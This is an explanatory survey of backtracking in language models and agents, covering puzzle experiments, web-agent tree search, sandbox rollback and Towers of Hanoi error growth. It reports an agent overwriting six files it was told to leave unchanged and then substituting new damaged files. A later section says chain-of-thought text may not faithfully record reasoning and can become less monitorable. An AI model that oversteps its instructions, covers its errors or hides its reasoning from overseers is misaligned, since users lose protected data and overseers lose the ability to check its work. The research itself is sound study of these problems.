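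DeepSeek gave R1, its model for general use, more guidance. Before reinforcement learning, the company trained R1 on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, so R1 sounds like someone thinking aloud partly because people taught it to. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively" often mark the points where the model reconsiders. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek described the model in less human terms after comments from peer reviewers.

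### CountDown and Sudoku at equal cost

Qin and colleagues tested whether backtracking is a better use of computation than best-of-n by giving both the same amount. For each of two games, they trained two small models from scratch, one on written-out depth-first searches and the other only on the correct solutions those searches found. The backtracking model wrote one text of up to 4,096 tokens per problem. The solutions-only model wrote many short answers, and a problem counted as solved if any of them was correct, which assumes an exact checker. Each test used 200 new problems.

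| | CountDown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples, backtracking model | 500,000 | 2.8 million |
| Training examples, solutions-only model | 285,000 | 2.8 million |
| Training problems solved by depth-first search | 57% | 98% |
| Parameters in each model | 17 million | 38 million |
| Steps to a solution | 3 | 50 to 60 |
| Better at equal computation | Solutions only | Backtracking |

The CountDown result reverses the ranking from Gandhi and colleagues, whose solutions-only model was not given extra attempts to make up for its short answers. Both experiments show that one long search can beat one short answer, but on CountDown, making many short attempts worked better than one long search.

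Qin and colleagues give two explanations for the loss on CountDown. The first is that the backtracking model learned a poor search order. It tended to hit many dead ends on the same problems as the depth-first search it had imitated, whereas the solutions-only model solved most of its problems within ten attempts. Among four sizes from 3 to 144 million parameters, the solutions-only model improved with size but the backtracking model did not, because it was already close to the limit set by its training searches. On Sudoku, where the training searches almost always succeeded, both kinds of model improved with size. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped the backtracking model on CountDown, but not enough to overtake the solutions-only model.

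The second explanation is that the model wrote out steps it could have done silently. In the example above, a player who reaches 18 and 11 can see, without writing lines W4 and W5, that they won't make 16. When the researchers removed the last search step from the training texts, the new model solved 124 of the 200 problems, compared with 102 for the original, but it failed on 19 that the original had solved. At equal computation, it performed about as well as the solutions-only model.

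Neither explanation accounts for Sudoku, where the backtracking model won. The researchers attribute this to the number of steps, because an attempt with 50 or more is likely to go wrong somewhere. Best-of-n then has to start again, while a backtracking model can keep the correct part of its work.

They tested this idea by changing the depth of each game. A "stacked" CountDown required solving two ordinary games in a row, and the solutions-only model's lead shrank or disappeared. In an easier Sudoku with ten more cells filled in, the backtracking model's lead shrank for the 38-million-parameter models, but the results for smaller models were unclear.

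The researchers then used reinforcement learning to continue training both CountDown models on problems they had already seen, rewarding correct solutions. The backtracking model improved at every budget and solved nearly 70% of the test problems at the largest one, well above the 57% that depth-first search had solved in the training set. Its pattern of dead ends also became less like that of the search it had imitated. The solutions-only model now solved just over 40% of the problems on its first attempt, but its answers had become so similar that extra attempts helped much less than before. The backtracking model therefore did better at large budgets, although it only matched what the solutions-only model had achieved before reinforcement learning.

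### How much backtracking to teach

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the number of backtracks in the training examples. They used existing models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, first trained them on artificial solutions with a fixed number of detours, and then applied reinforcement learning. In each detour, the text entered a wrong branch, went back to the last good decision and continued from there. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, the largest of the three models, were as follows:

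| Puzzle | No backtracks | 1 backtrack | 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 3 (Sudoku: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D, finding the rule that transforms a pattern | 94.1% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| CountDown | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Sudoku | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 28.0% |

The best number of backtracks rose with the difficulty of the puzzle, which fits the effect of depth that Qin and colleagues found. The exact numbers are less reliable than this trend. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5-3B reached 28.9% after training on examples with five backtracks but 0% with one or ten, so the training was probably unstable.

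Reinforcement learning alone did not produce much backtracking in these experiments. On most puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B kept writing solutions without backtracking. On CountDown it sometimes corrected itself, but often by redoing the whole calculation instead of finding the mistake. On Sudoku it made no progress beyond a small reward for the correct format. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successful behaviour that a model already shows occasionally, so it cannot teach Sudoku to a model that never solves one. R1-Zero started from a far larger model, which may be why it needed no such examples.

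### Does the backtracking in reasoning models help?

In puzzles like these, a program can identify the state that each backtrack leads to. Backtracking is harder to identify in ordinary reasoning, where "wait" might introduce a new approach, a check or nothing useful. *First Try Matters* (Kang et al., 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after reaching a first answer to a mathematics problem. The models mostly confirmed that answer and rarely changed it. Training on texts with more reflection mainly made first answers more accurate and had little effect on the ability to correct wrong ones.

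A check can be useful even if it mostly confirms the model's first answer. Suppose the first answer is right 90% of the time, and the check catches half of the wrong answers without rejecting any right ones. The check then confirms the first answer 95% of the time, yet it halves the number of errors. How often the check confirms the first answer matters less than how many wrong answers the model corrects, how many right ones it makes wrong and how many tokens it uses.

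Backtracking can also come too early. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang et al., 2025) found that reasoning models often dropped a promising approach before developing it far enough, and that wrong answers tended to contain more switches. Hard problems may cause both the switches and the errors. But when the researchers made the model less likely to produce the words that begin a new approach, its accuracy on difficult problems improved, so at least some of the switches were harmful.

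A model also has to backtrack on the right problems. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, found that two small models trained on R1's output were bad at this. The first word of the reasoning largely determined what followed. When the researchers made the text begin with "Okay" or "Alright", the models checked and revised their work, wrote much longer answers and did better on mathematics tests. When it began with "To", they usually reasoned straight to an answer. Without a forced opening, they tended to reason too much about simple facts, such as the capital of France, which lowered their accuracy. They reasoned too little on arithmetic in unusual bases, such as 6 + 3 in base 7 (which is 12), where an opening such as "Okay" improved their results by up to 60%.

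The same study, published in May 2026, examined why training for reasoning often raises pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, but lowers pass@k for large k. The researchers attribute the drop to "forks in the road", points in the training examples where several continuations look equally good and the text follows one without explaining why.

They tested this with a puzzle in which the model had to follow a chain of calculations from a starting point to a target. At the first step it had to choose between two branches, and the training solution took the right one. As training continued, pass@1 rose, but pass@k for larger k rose and then fell. The model became very confident in its choice of branch, even when that choice was wrong. When they wrote the solutions backwards from the target, so that the model didn't have to choose, performance stayed nearly perfect for every k.

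This matters for backtracking because a model can return to a fork and still take the same branch. Its search is limited to the alternatives it is reasonably likely to propose. The model may still be able to produce the others, however. When Nguyen and colleagues chose the first word at random from the model's eight most likely candidates, pass@k recovered much of what it had lost.

### Backtracking without words

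Some experimental models do their intermediate work without writing anything. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied one of these, the 3.5-billion-parameter model Huginn. It passes its activations through the same group of layers repeatedly before it answers. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so it can give an answer after any of them. Cui and Ye recorded its probabilities for four possible answers after each of 30 passes to track how its preferred answer changed.

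For instance, when asked what starfish are, the model first leaned towards "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm", the correct answer. The researchers counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three passes in a row and the model later settled on a different one that had also led for at least three. The model backtracked in 32% of cases across 260 questions, each asked with its answers in 25 different orders. In 72% of the backtracks, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, so the model often seemed to move away from a superficial match.

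Cases with backtracking were 34% more accurate than cases without it, but this doesn't prove that backtracking caused the difference, because nobody prevented the model from backtracking to measure the effect. After a backtrack, the new answer was correct only 52% of the time. If the 34% is a relative difference, the cases without backtracking were correct about 39% of the time. The categories for the abandoned answer cover only wrong options and add up to 100%, so they leave out any cases where the model gave up a right answer, which would show how much harm backtracking does.

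This result is compatible with the finding that written reflection rarely changes an answer, because the two studies looked at different moments. Kang and colleagues looked only at what happened after a reasoning model had written an answer, by which time it might already have considered and rejected others. Cui and Ye tracked the preferences as they formed, before the model had written anything. The finding about premature switching concerns a third moment, when a model is partway through a long solution and an abandoned approach may have been the right one. On a multiple-choice question, the model has little unfinished work to lose by switching. Whether backtracking helps therefore depends on when it happens and how good the abandoned work was, which can't be measured by counting the word "wait".

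### What a reader can learn from the text

A search program can record exactly which states it kept and discarded, even if the reasons for the model's ratings remain unclear. When the model searches inside a chain of thought, the only record is the text it wrote, which may not match the process that produced the answer.

The experiments above give several reasons for doubt. The CountDown model that skipped the last search step did part of its work without writing it down, and it solved more problems than the model that wrote out everything. In the models trained on R1's output, an opening word such as "Okay" could decide whether the model checked its work, but a reader would have no reason to suspect this. Cui and Ye suggest that a misleading chain of thought may be an incomplete account of a real search in the model's internal numbers. Their experiment can't confirm this, because Huginn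 wrote no chain of thought to compare with its internal changes.

Training doesn't necessarily make the text a faithful record either. R1-Zero's rewards depended on the answer and the format, so a correct answer in the right format earned the full reward even if the explanation was misleading. The model also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly reduced performance. A reward like this doesn't make the text describe more accurately how the model reached its answer.

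In September 2026, OpenAI said that the chain of thought of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable, meaning that it was harder to tell from the text what the model was doing. When such a model runs its own search, users have less evidence of which alternatives it considered and why it stopped.

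## Web agents that must undo real actions

Returning to an earlier thought takes almost no work, because only the text has to change. An agent that acts on a real computer also has to reverse its changes to the disk, as Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox*.

Websites are harder still, because part of their state sits on a server that the agent can't see. Suppose a shopping agent puts a lamp in the basket, scrolls down and types half an address. Pressing the browser's back button may lose the scroll position and the address, but the lamp stays in the basket. To get back to where it was, the agent has to find the basket and remove the lamp. If it has already placed the order, the site may offer no way to reverse it.

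### Going back by starting again

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) ran a best-first search on working copies of websites. One set of tasks, WebArena, has 812 tasks on copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site, a content management system and a map. Another, VisualWebArena, has 910 tasks that involve images. Each round of the search had four steps:

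1. The program took the most promising page from the frontier and returned to it.
2. GPT-4o, acting as judge, looked at screenshots of the run so far and labelled the task complete (1), unfinished but on course (0.5) or failed (0). The program averaged 20 such verdicts. With 4 "complete", 10 "on course" and 6 "failed", the rating would be (4 + 5) / 20 = 0.45.
3. GPT-4o proposed a next action 20 times, and the program kept the five most frequent proposals.
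4. The program carried out each of the five and added the resulting pages to the frontier.

The search ended when a rating passed a threshold or after 20 pages. The program then went to the best page it had found, and it could take at most five actions per task.

To return to an earlier page, the program reset the whole site and repeated every action that had led there. The number of repeated actions grows with depth. Suppose each page offers two actions worth trying, and the search visits every page up to three actions deep:

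| Depth | Pages | Actions with reset and replay | Actions if pages could be stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 × 3 = 24 | 8 |
| Total | 14 | 34 | 14 |

Replay takes 34 actions, 20 of which only repeat earlier ones, and the resets also take time. A depth-first search would need 24 actions because it could continue from each page to the one below it, but a best-first search jumps between branches. With five actions per page, as in the experiment, trying everything on a page four actions deep takes up to 5 × 5 = 25 actions to see five new pages. New pages kept their parent's rating until the program came back to them, because rating each one immediately would have required more backtracking.

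| Tasks and model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena, GPT-4o | 15.0% | 19.2% |
| WebArena, Llama-3-70B | 7.6% | 10.1% |
| VisualWebArena, GPT-4o | 18.9% | 26.4% |
| VisualWebArena, Llama-3-70B | 7.6% | 16.7% |

In 2024 even the improved agents were far behind people, who complete 78% of the WebArena tasks and 89% of the VisualWebArena tasks. The search could also use up to 20 times as many model calls.

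Much of the gain depended on the judge. On 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks, search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 24.5% to 37.0%, but only to 28.5% when the judge gave one verdict per page instead of 20. A perfect judge would have brought it to 43.5%. Koh and colleagues also tried best-of-n, with the same judge choosing among complete runs. Its success rate levelled off at about 30%, and the agent had to finish every run, including any purchase, before the judge could compare them.

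Reset and replay worked because the researchers owned the sites. A real shop won't restore its database for a customer's agent, and without a reset, replaying a run that includes an order would place the order again. Koh and colleagues named placing an order as hard to undo, and suggested training a classifier to keep the search away from such actions.

### How WebOperator avoids the reset

In *WebOperator*, Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) described a search program that doesn't need to reset the site. It distinguishes *temporary state*, such as the scroll position, open menus and open tabs, from *persistent state*, such as the site's database and the browser's cookies. It then sorts actions into four types:

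- *Safe* actions change only temporary state. Scrolling and following a link are examples.
- *Destructive* actions change persistent state. The term covers harmless changes that the user asked for, such as posting a comment, as well as deletions.
- *Terminating* actions end the task, usually with an answer.
- *Invalid* actions would cause an error, such as a click on a disabled button.

In outline, the program works like this:

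```
O1  candidates = up to three valid actions the model proposes for this page
O2  rate each candidate without carrying it out, and merge duplicates
O3  add them to the frontier and choose one, usually a safe one
O4  if it ends the task: stop
O5  if it belongs to another page: try to return there in a second tab
O6      if the return fails, drop the action and choose again
O7  carry out the action and record the browser's network requests
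O8  if persistent state changed: make this page the new root, empty the frontier
O9  return to O1
```

The three candidates at O1 come from three prompts that differ in the amount of history, the examples from past tasks and the wording of the goal. If a candidate is invalid, the model gets an explanation and tries again.

At O2, the judge (again GPT-4o) compares each proposal with a checklist of subgoals that it wrote at the start. WebOperator can therefore reject a purchase without making it, whereas Koh's program had to carry out an action before rating the result. When two proposals are equivalent, WebOperator adds their ratings, so two versions of an action rated 0.4 each beat a different action rated 0.5.

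The program checks for destructive actions twice. The first check, before an action, applies a few simple rules to the page element involved. Links and scrolling count as safe. Clicking a button or pressing Enter counts as potentially destructive, unless the button has a label such as "back", "search" or "refresh". If the user isn't logged in, everything counts as safe. Flagged actions go to the back of the queue, so the search usually tries the safe ones first.

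The second check looks at the requests the browser sent during the action. Browsers normally fetch information with GET requests and send changes with POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE. If the browser sent any of those four, the program treats the action as having changed persistent state.

WebOperator returns to an earlier page by opening a second browser tab and loading the nearest *checkpoint*, a page with its own address that looks the same after a refresh. It then repeats only the actions that led from the checkpoint to the earlier page. For example, to get back to a lamp in a particular colour, it can load the lamp's page and select the colour, without repeating the search that found the lamp.

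Before repeating each action in the second tab, the program compares the page with a snapshot from the first visit. The element it is about to use must still exist, with the same label and value, and the surrounding elements must match too. If any check fails, the program closes the second tab and continues from the original, which it has left untouched. If every check passes, it keeps the second tab and closes the original.

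After a destructive action, the old snapshots may be wrong. For example, a snapshot that lists a comment is out of date once the agent deletes that comment. The program therefore discards the whole tree and continues from the current page as the new root. This prevents the search from planning with outdated pages, but it doesn't reverse the deletion.

### What the search added

WebOperator completed 54.6% of the WebArena tasks with GPT-4o, as of December 2025. The other tree searches with the same model had completed 19.2% (Koh and colleagues), 35.8% and 37.2%. The budgets are not directly comparable, because WebOperator had 20 steps for a whole task, while Koh's program could examine 20 pages before each action. With 10 steps, WebOperator still completed 42.7%, more than the other tree searches. But ScribeAgent, the best agent without tree search in the same comparison, had already completed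 53.0%.

Tests on 155 of the tasks show where the improvement came from. Each row adds one part to the version above it:

| Version | Tasks completed | Actions proposed per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop of the ReAct type | 47.7% | 9.3 |
| Only actions possible on the current page | 49.0% | 9.2 |
| Rejection of invalid actions | 53.5% | 8.7 |
| Several candidates per page | 52.9% | 24.1 |
| Merging of duplicates | 54.2% | 25.4 |
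| Varied prompts | 54.8% | 25.3 |
| Plain tree search | 51.6% | 24.8 |
| Handling of destructive actions, and checkpoints | 51.6% | 27.1 |
| Rules for choosing among types of action | 58.7% | 29.7 |
| Returns in a second tab | 60.0% | 31.3 |

Plain tree search made the agent worse. Handling destructive actions brought no overall improvement by itself, but it may have made the later rules for choosing an action possible, since they use the same types of action. Those rules added 11 completed tasks, the largest gain in the table, and the second tab added two, which could be chance. A much simpler agent, which took one action at a time and rejected invalid ones, completed 83 of the 155 tasks and proposed less than a third as many actions as the full system, which completed 93.

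Search still helped the agent recover from mistakes. About 40% of the successful runs on the full set of tasks included at least one backtrack, though fewer than 3% needed five or more. On 129 tasks on real websites, WebOperator completed 63.6%, compared with 48.8% for the agent AgentOccam. It did slightly worse than AgentOccam on Google Search, where the direct route is usually right.

### Where the rules misfire

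Only about 37% of the actions that WebOperator flagged in advance changed persistent state. A false alarm at this stage just delays a useful action, but a missed action is more serious because the second check can detect it only after the change has happened.

Both checks depend on websites following conventions. A logout link passes the first check because it is a link, and it passes the second if the site uses a GET request for it, but Dihan and colleagues count logging out as a permanent change. A contact form can send a real message even when nobody is logged in. Some sites also use POST for ordinary searches, which would make the program discard a tree that is still valid.

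Dihan and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may fail on unusual pages and regard the second tab as a backup. It can stop the program from continuing on a page that has changed, but it isn't a sandbox, because both tabs belong to the same user and reach the same server. If the program mistakes a destructive action for a safe one and repeats it in the second tab, the change happens again. On pages that change constantly, the snapshots may never match, in which case the search becomes a single forward run.

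Some errors also appear too late for the agent to learn from them. On the forum site, filling in the address field of a new post caused a server error, but the error appeared only after the agent had added a title and text and submitted the post. The message didn't show which step had caused the error, so the agent kept repeating the same steps until it failed the task.

### When the program can copy everything

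Changes to a code repository are easier to undo, since a developer can run the agent in a sandbox and save a copy of the sandbox. Git restores files but not running programs, so a program may still hold data in memory from the version of a file that was undone. The files and the running programs therefore have to be restored to the same moment.

One way to return an agent to an earlier state is to copy the original files back, restart everything and repeat the agent's commands. Dong and colleagues replayed tree searches for software repairs and found that this took 14.2 seconds on average, with only 4% of that time spent copying files. Each search needed about 28 such returns, or more than six minutes of waiting.

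DeltaBox, a sandbox built by Dong and colleagues, saves only what has changed. On average, about 12% of the memory and 0.005% of the files changed between steps. At each checkpoint, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of file changes and starts a new one on top, so it can go back by switching to an older set of layers. For memory, it keeps a frozen copy of the running program and starts a new program from it. The two share memory until one changes something. Returning to a checkpoint took 1.86 milliseconds on average, compared with 425 for a commercial type of sandbox that saves a whole virtual machine. Making a checkpoint took about 11 milliseconds, and DeltaBox hid this delay by making the checkpoint while the language model was generating its next reply.

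How much an agent can explore depends partly on the time and memory it needs to return to an earlier state. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes this problem for interactive tools such as chip-design software. If the agent must relaunch the tool from a saved file each time it goes back, it either tries fewer alternatives or uses much more time and memory to try them.

### Letting the model choose where to return

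DeltaBox serves a search program that decides when to go back. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the model decide instead. The system saves the context and files before every decision, and the agent can choose "rewind" as an action. When the agent is stuck, it reads summaries of its earlier steps, picks a step to return to and writes a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and context from that point and adds the note to the prompt.

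The test used 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 requirements that ordinary code could check. After each submission, the agent was told only the first requirement it had failed to meet. A run ended in failure if the same requirement came up five times in a row.

| Version, with GPT-5.4 | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Context and note, but files not restored | 43.9% |
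| Files and note, but context not restored | 65.9% |
| Files and context, but no note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context but not the files was worse than never going back, because the model worked from a record that didn't match the disk. Leaving out the note also did harm, because the model was more likely to repeat a failed attempt.

The size of the gain depends on the tasks. Zhuang and colleagues built these assignments themselves, and many include operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, which favours a system with saved copies. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, AgentRewind raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%. Starting over with notes on earlier attempts lowered it to 70.8%. AgentRewind also relied on outside checks to show that the agent was stuck, and many real tasks have no such checks.

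| Question | Koh and colleagues | WebOperator | AgentRewind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step? | Code, by rating | Code, by rating and type of action | The model |
| Where is the state kept? | On the site, with a list of the actions that lead to each page | On the site, with snapshots of earlier pages | In saved copies of the files and context |
| Who judges progress? | The model, after each action | The model, before each action | Exact checks of each submission |
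| What does a backtrack restore? | The whole site, by reset and replay | The page, but nothing on the server | The files and the context, with a note on the failure |
| Who decides to stop? | The model, within a limit of five actions | The model proposes stopping and code decides when to accept | The checks, or five identical failures |

### Training an agent to keep its own tree

Being able to go back helps an agent little if it never looks for alternatives. In *Clearing the Fog*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that moves such as going back or opening the next page of results made up only about one in a thousand actions in the human demonstrations for WebShop, the simulated shop in the Auto-GPT tests. Agents trained on these demonstrations tended to buy the first product that looked right.

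For their method, SAFARI, the researchers had GPT-4o keep a tree of its actions as it worked. GPT-4o attached a short note to each branch, such as "dead end" or "acceptable but too expensive", and could return to any earlier branch. The researchers kept the successful runs, favoring shorter ones, and trained two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to imitate them. They then had each small model propose actions at points in those runs. They compared the outcome of each proposed action with the outcome of GPT-4o's action, and trained the small model to prefer the action that led to the better result.

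Keeping the tree helped GPT-4o even without training. Its average score in the shop, where 1 is a perfect purchase, rose from 0.58 to 0.71, while just telling it to explore raised the score only to 0.59. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.72, compared with 0.70 for the same model under the best of the other training methods. The advantage was larger with the other model and on the other tasks.

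The trained agent explored more on difficult tasks. SAFARI raised the average score from 0.23 to 0.45 on tasks where the best rival method scored below 0.5, but scored 0.89 on those where the rival had a perfect score. Guan and colleagues conclude that exploration helps on hard tasks and slightly lowers scores on easy ones. But they sorted the tasks by the rival's scores, so any method whose chance successes and failures fell on different tasks would show some of the same pattern.

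Going back in the tree also does not by itself undo any action. In the shop, the agent goes back by using the site's own buttons, but in the database and science tasks it only moves a marker to an earlier branch. In one example, an agent trying to freeze orange juice goes from the kitchen to the workshop, finds no juicer there and moves its marker back to the kitchen. In the simulation, it is still in the workshop. This is harmless when the agent has only looked around or read from a database, but if it had deleted a record, moving the marker would not restore it.

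### Actions that no system can take back

A rollback covers only what the system has saved. AgentRewind restores the agent's working folder but can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. It avoids repeating them by restoring the earlier steps from a log instead of carrying them out again. *Planarian* (2026) also includes the state of remote services in its snapshots, even when a service has no function for saving or restoring it. But restoring a mailbox doesn't help if the recipient has already read the email, and cancelling an order doesn't help if the shop has already used the payment details or shipped the goods. The only protection against an irreversible action is to stop the agent before it acts, for example by requiring a person's approval.

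Whether an action is irreversible can depend on what came before it. One of the assignments by Zhuang and colleagues asks the agent to remove leaked passwords from a code repository's history and to recover unfinished work that coworkers had lost. The lost work survives only as fragments that no branch of the repository refers to, and thoroughly removing the passwords permanently deletes such fragments. The agent can therefore complete both jobs only if it recovers the work first.

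Another of their assignments shows how easily an agent can destroy data without warning. The agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini, had to repair a software library for astronomical images and catalogue a set of image files. Six of the files had been deliberately damaged for use in tests, and the agent had instructions to leave them unchanged. It repaired the library correctly but ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six files with valid images.

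With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, returned to the step before it and finished the assignment with the original files intact. An agent that could only start over recovered the files each time but lost its repairs to the library, and it failed in all 26 attempts. The agent that could neither rewind nor start over tried to replace the lost originals with new damaged files. The library correctly rejected the new files, but their contents didn't match the originals.

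## Towers of Hanoi and the growth of errors over many steps

In the astronomy assignment, one wrong setting led the agent to overwrite six files. A longer task gives more chances for such a mistake, even if every step is easy. Researchers can study this effect by itself in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where the moves are simple, code can check each one, and an extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution.

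The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start in a stack on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to rebuild the stack on the third peg, moving one disk at a time and never putting a disk on a smaller one. The largest disk can't move to the third peg until the other n − 1 are on the middle peg. So the player moves n − 1 disks to the middle peg, moves the largest disk once, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

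M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

Since M(1) = 1, the values of M(n) are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, and in general M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Eight disks take 255 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

### Writing out every move in one answer

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on this puzzle and three others without tools. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which could write up to 64,000 tokens and had to list every move. The researchers collected 25 answers for each puzzle size and checked each move with a simulator. An answer was correct if every move was legal and the last one completed the puzzle, even if it took more moves than necessary.

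Claude solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time and the eight-disk puzzle almost never. R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of its attempts but failed with nine disks. The models also started to write less reasoning near the size at which they began to fail, although they had plenty of tokens left.

The models' accuracy on Hanoi collapsed at about the same number of disks whether or not the prompt contained the complete recursive procedure. Providing a procedure also did not help in Checkers Jumping, where red and blue pieces swap sides along a row of squares. But that procedure was a backtracking search, so the model still had to find the solution. The Hanoi result is therefore better evidence that the models had trouble carrying out a method they already had.

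### Which objections hold

The best-known reply is *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who credited the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. It argued that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long list of moves. One of its objections was that some solutions exceed the limit on output. At roughly ten tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, which is over the limit. A solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000, but the prompt told models to include the complete list in their reasoning as well as in the answer, which would double the total. The objection holds for the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those with more than 12 disks. It doesn't explain the failures with eight disks, where the list takes only about 2,600 tokens.

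*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) discusses a variant of this objection, in which a model gives up because it predicts that the full solution won't fit. This could explain why the models wrote less on long puzzles, but it explains less well where the errors occurred. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, even though the full list was short enough to finish.

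Lawsen correctly replied that some of the puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river under rules about who may be left together, and six or more pairs cannot all get across with a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs. However, the models mostly failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. Including the impossible puzzles also doesn't affect the Hanoi results.

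The reply also pointed out that the same models can write a short function that produces the whole Hanoi solution. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, take this as a sign that the models understand the method but fail to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues answer that they wanted to test reasoning without tools. Writing the function shows that the models can work out a solution, but it doesn't change the finding about execution. Asking for the function is still the better choice for anyone who only needs the moves.

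### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and no error is ever corrected, then the chance of completing s steps is p^s. Each added disk roughly doubles s, so it roughly squares the success rate. A model that succeeds 90% of the time would drop to 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% as five more disks are added one at a time, even though it is no worse at any single move. Compounding errors therefore explain some of the apparent collapse.

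Claude's accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate per move would predict. If "almost every time" means 95% with five disks, a constant rate would give 66% with eight, but Claude almost never succeeded. It must have made more errors per move on longer puzzles. R1 did slightly worse at temperature zero and already failed with eight disks, so randomness in picking tokens was not the main cause, at least for that model.

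*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured a rising error rate in a simpler task. Models were given a dictionary with a number for each of a set of five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would have a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69 turns without an error. With 99.9% accuracy, that would rise to 693 turns. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but without a chain of thought, even the best of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns.

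To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors there were, the less accurate the models were on turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. After many wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation of the text, which may also be how Auto-GPT got stuck in loops.

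Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. It is also unlikely to explain the Hanoi failures, because the list of moves contains no errors before the first wrong move, though the model's drafts might.

Reasoning also let models do far more steps in one turn. In September 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 9,750 additions. Adding is easier than Hanoi in that a model can do parts of the sum in any order.

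### One move per call

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a program to solve the puzzle with 20 disks. The program called gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that is not a reasoning model, for one move at a time. Each prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a fixed rule:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
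- Otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

In outline, the program works like this:

```
H1  state = all 20 disks on the first peg;  previous = none
H2  repeat 1,048,575 times:
H3      votes = empty
H4      until one answer is 3 votes ahead of every other:
H5          reply = model(rule, previous, state)
H6          if reply is too long or badly formed: discard it
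H7          otherwise: add a vote for (reply.move, reply.new_state)
H8      previous, state = the answer with the most votes
```

Each call starts afresh, so the model's input contains no record of earlier mistakes. At H6, the program discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, including any whose new position doesn't contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. It then calls the model again instead of trying to repair the reply.

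### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose there are only two candidate answers, the right one with probability p and a wrong one with probability 1 − p, and voting ends when one of them leads by k. If the right answer wins after j votes for the wrong one, it has k + j votes, so that particular sequence has probability p^(k+j) × (1 − p)^j. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^j × (1 − p)^(k+j). The first is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever the value of j. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

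1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

Raising this to the power s gives the chance of getting all s steps right. For p = 99% and 20 disks, the results are as follows:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong step | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

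Each extra vote in the required lead makes errors about 99 times rarer, so the task can be about 99 times as long for the same overall success rate. The required lead therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total cost of the model calls grows in proportion to s × ln s. With more than two candidates, the wrong votes are split, so the right answer is more likely to win.

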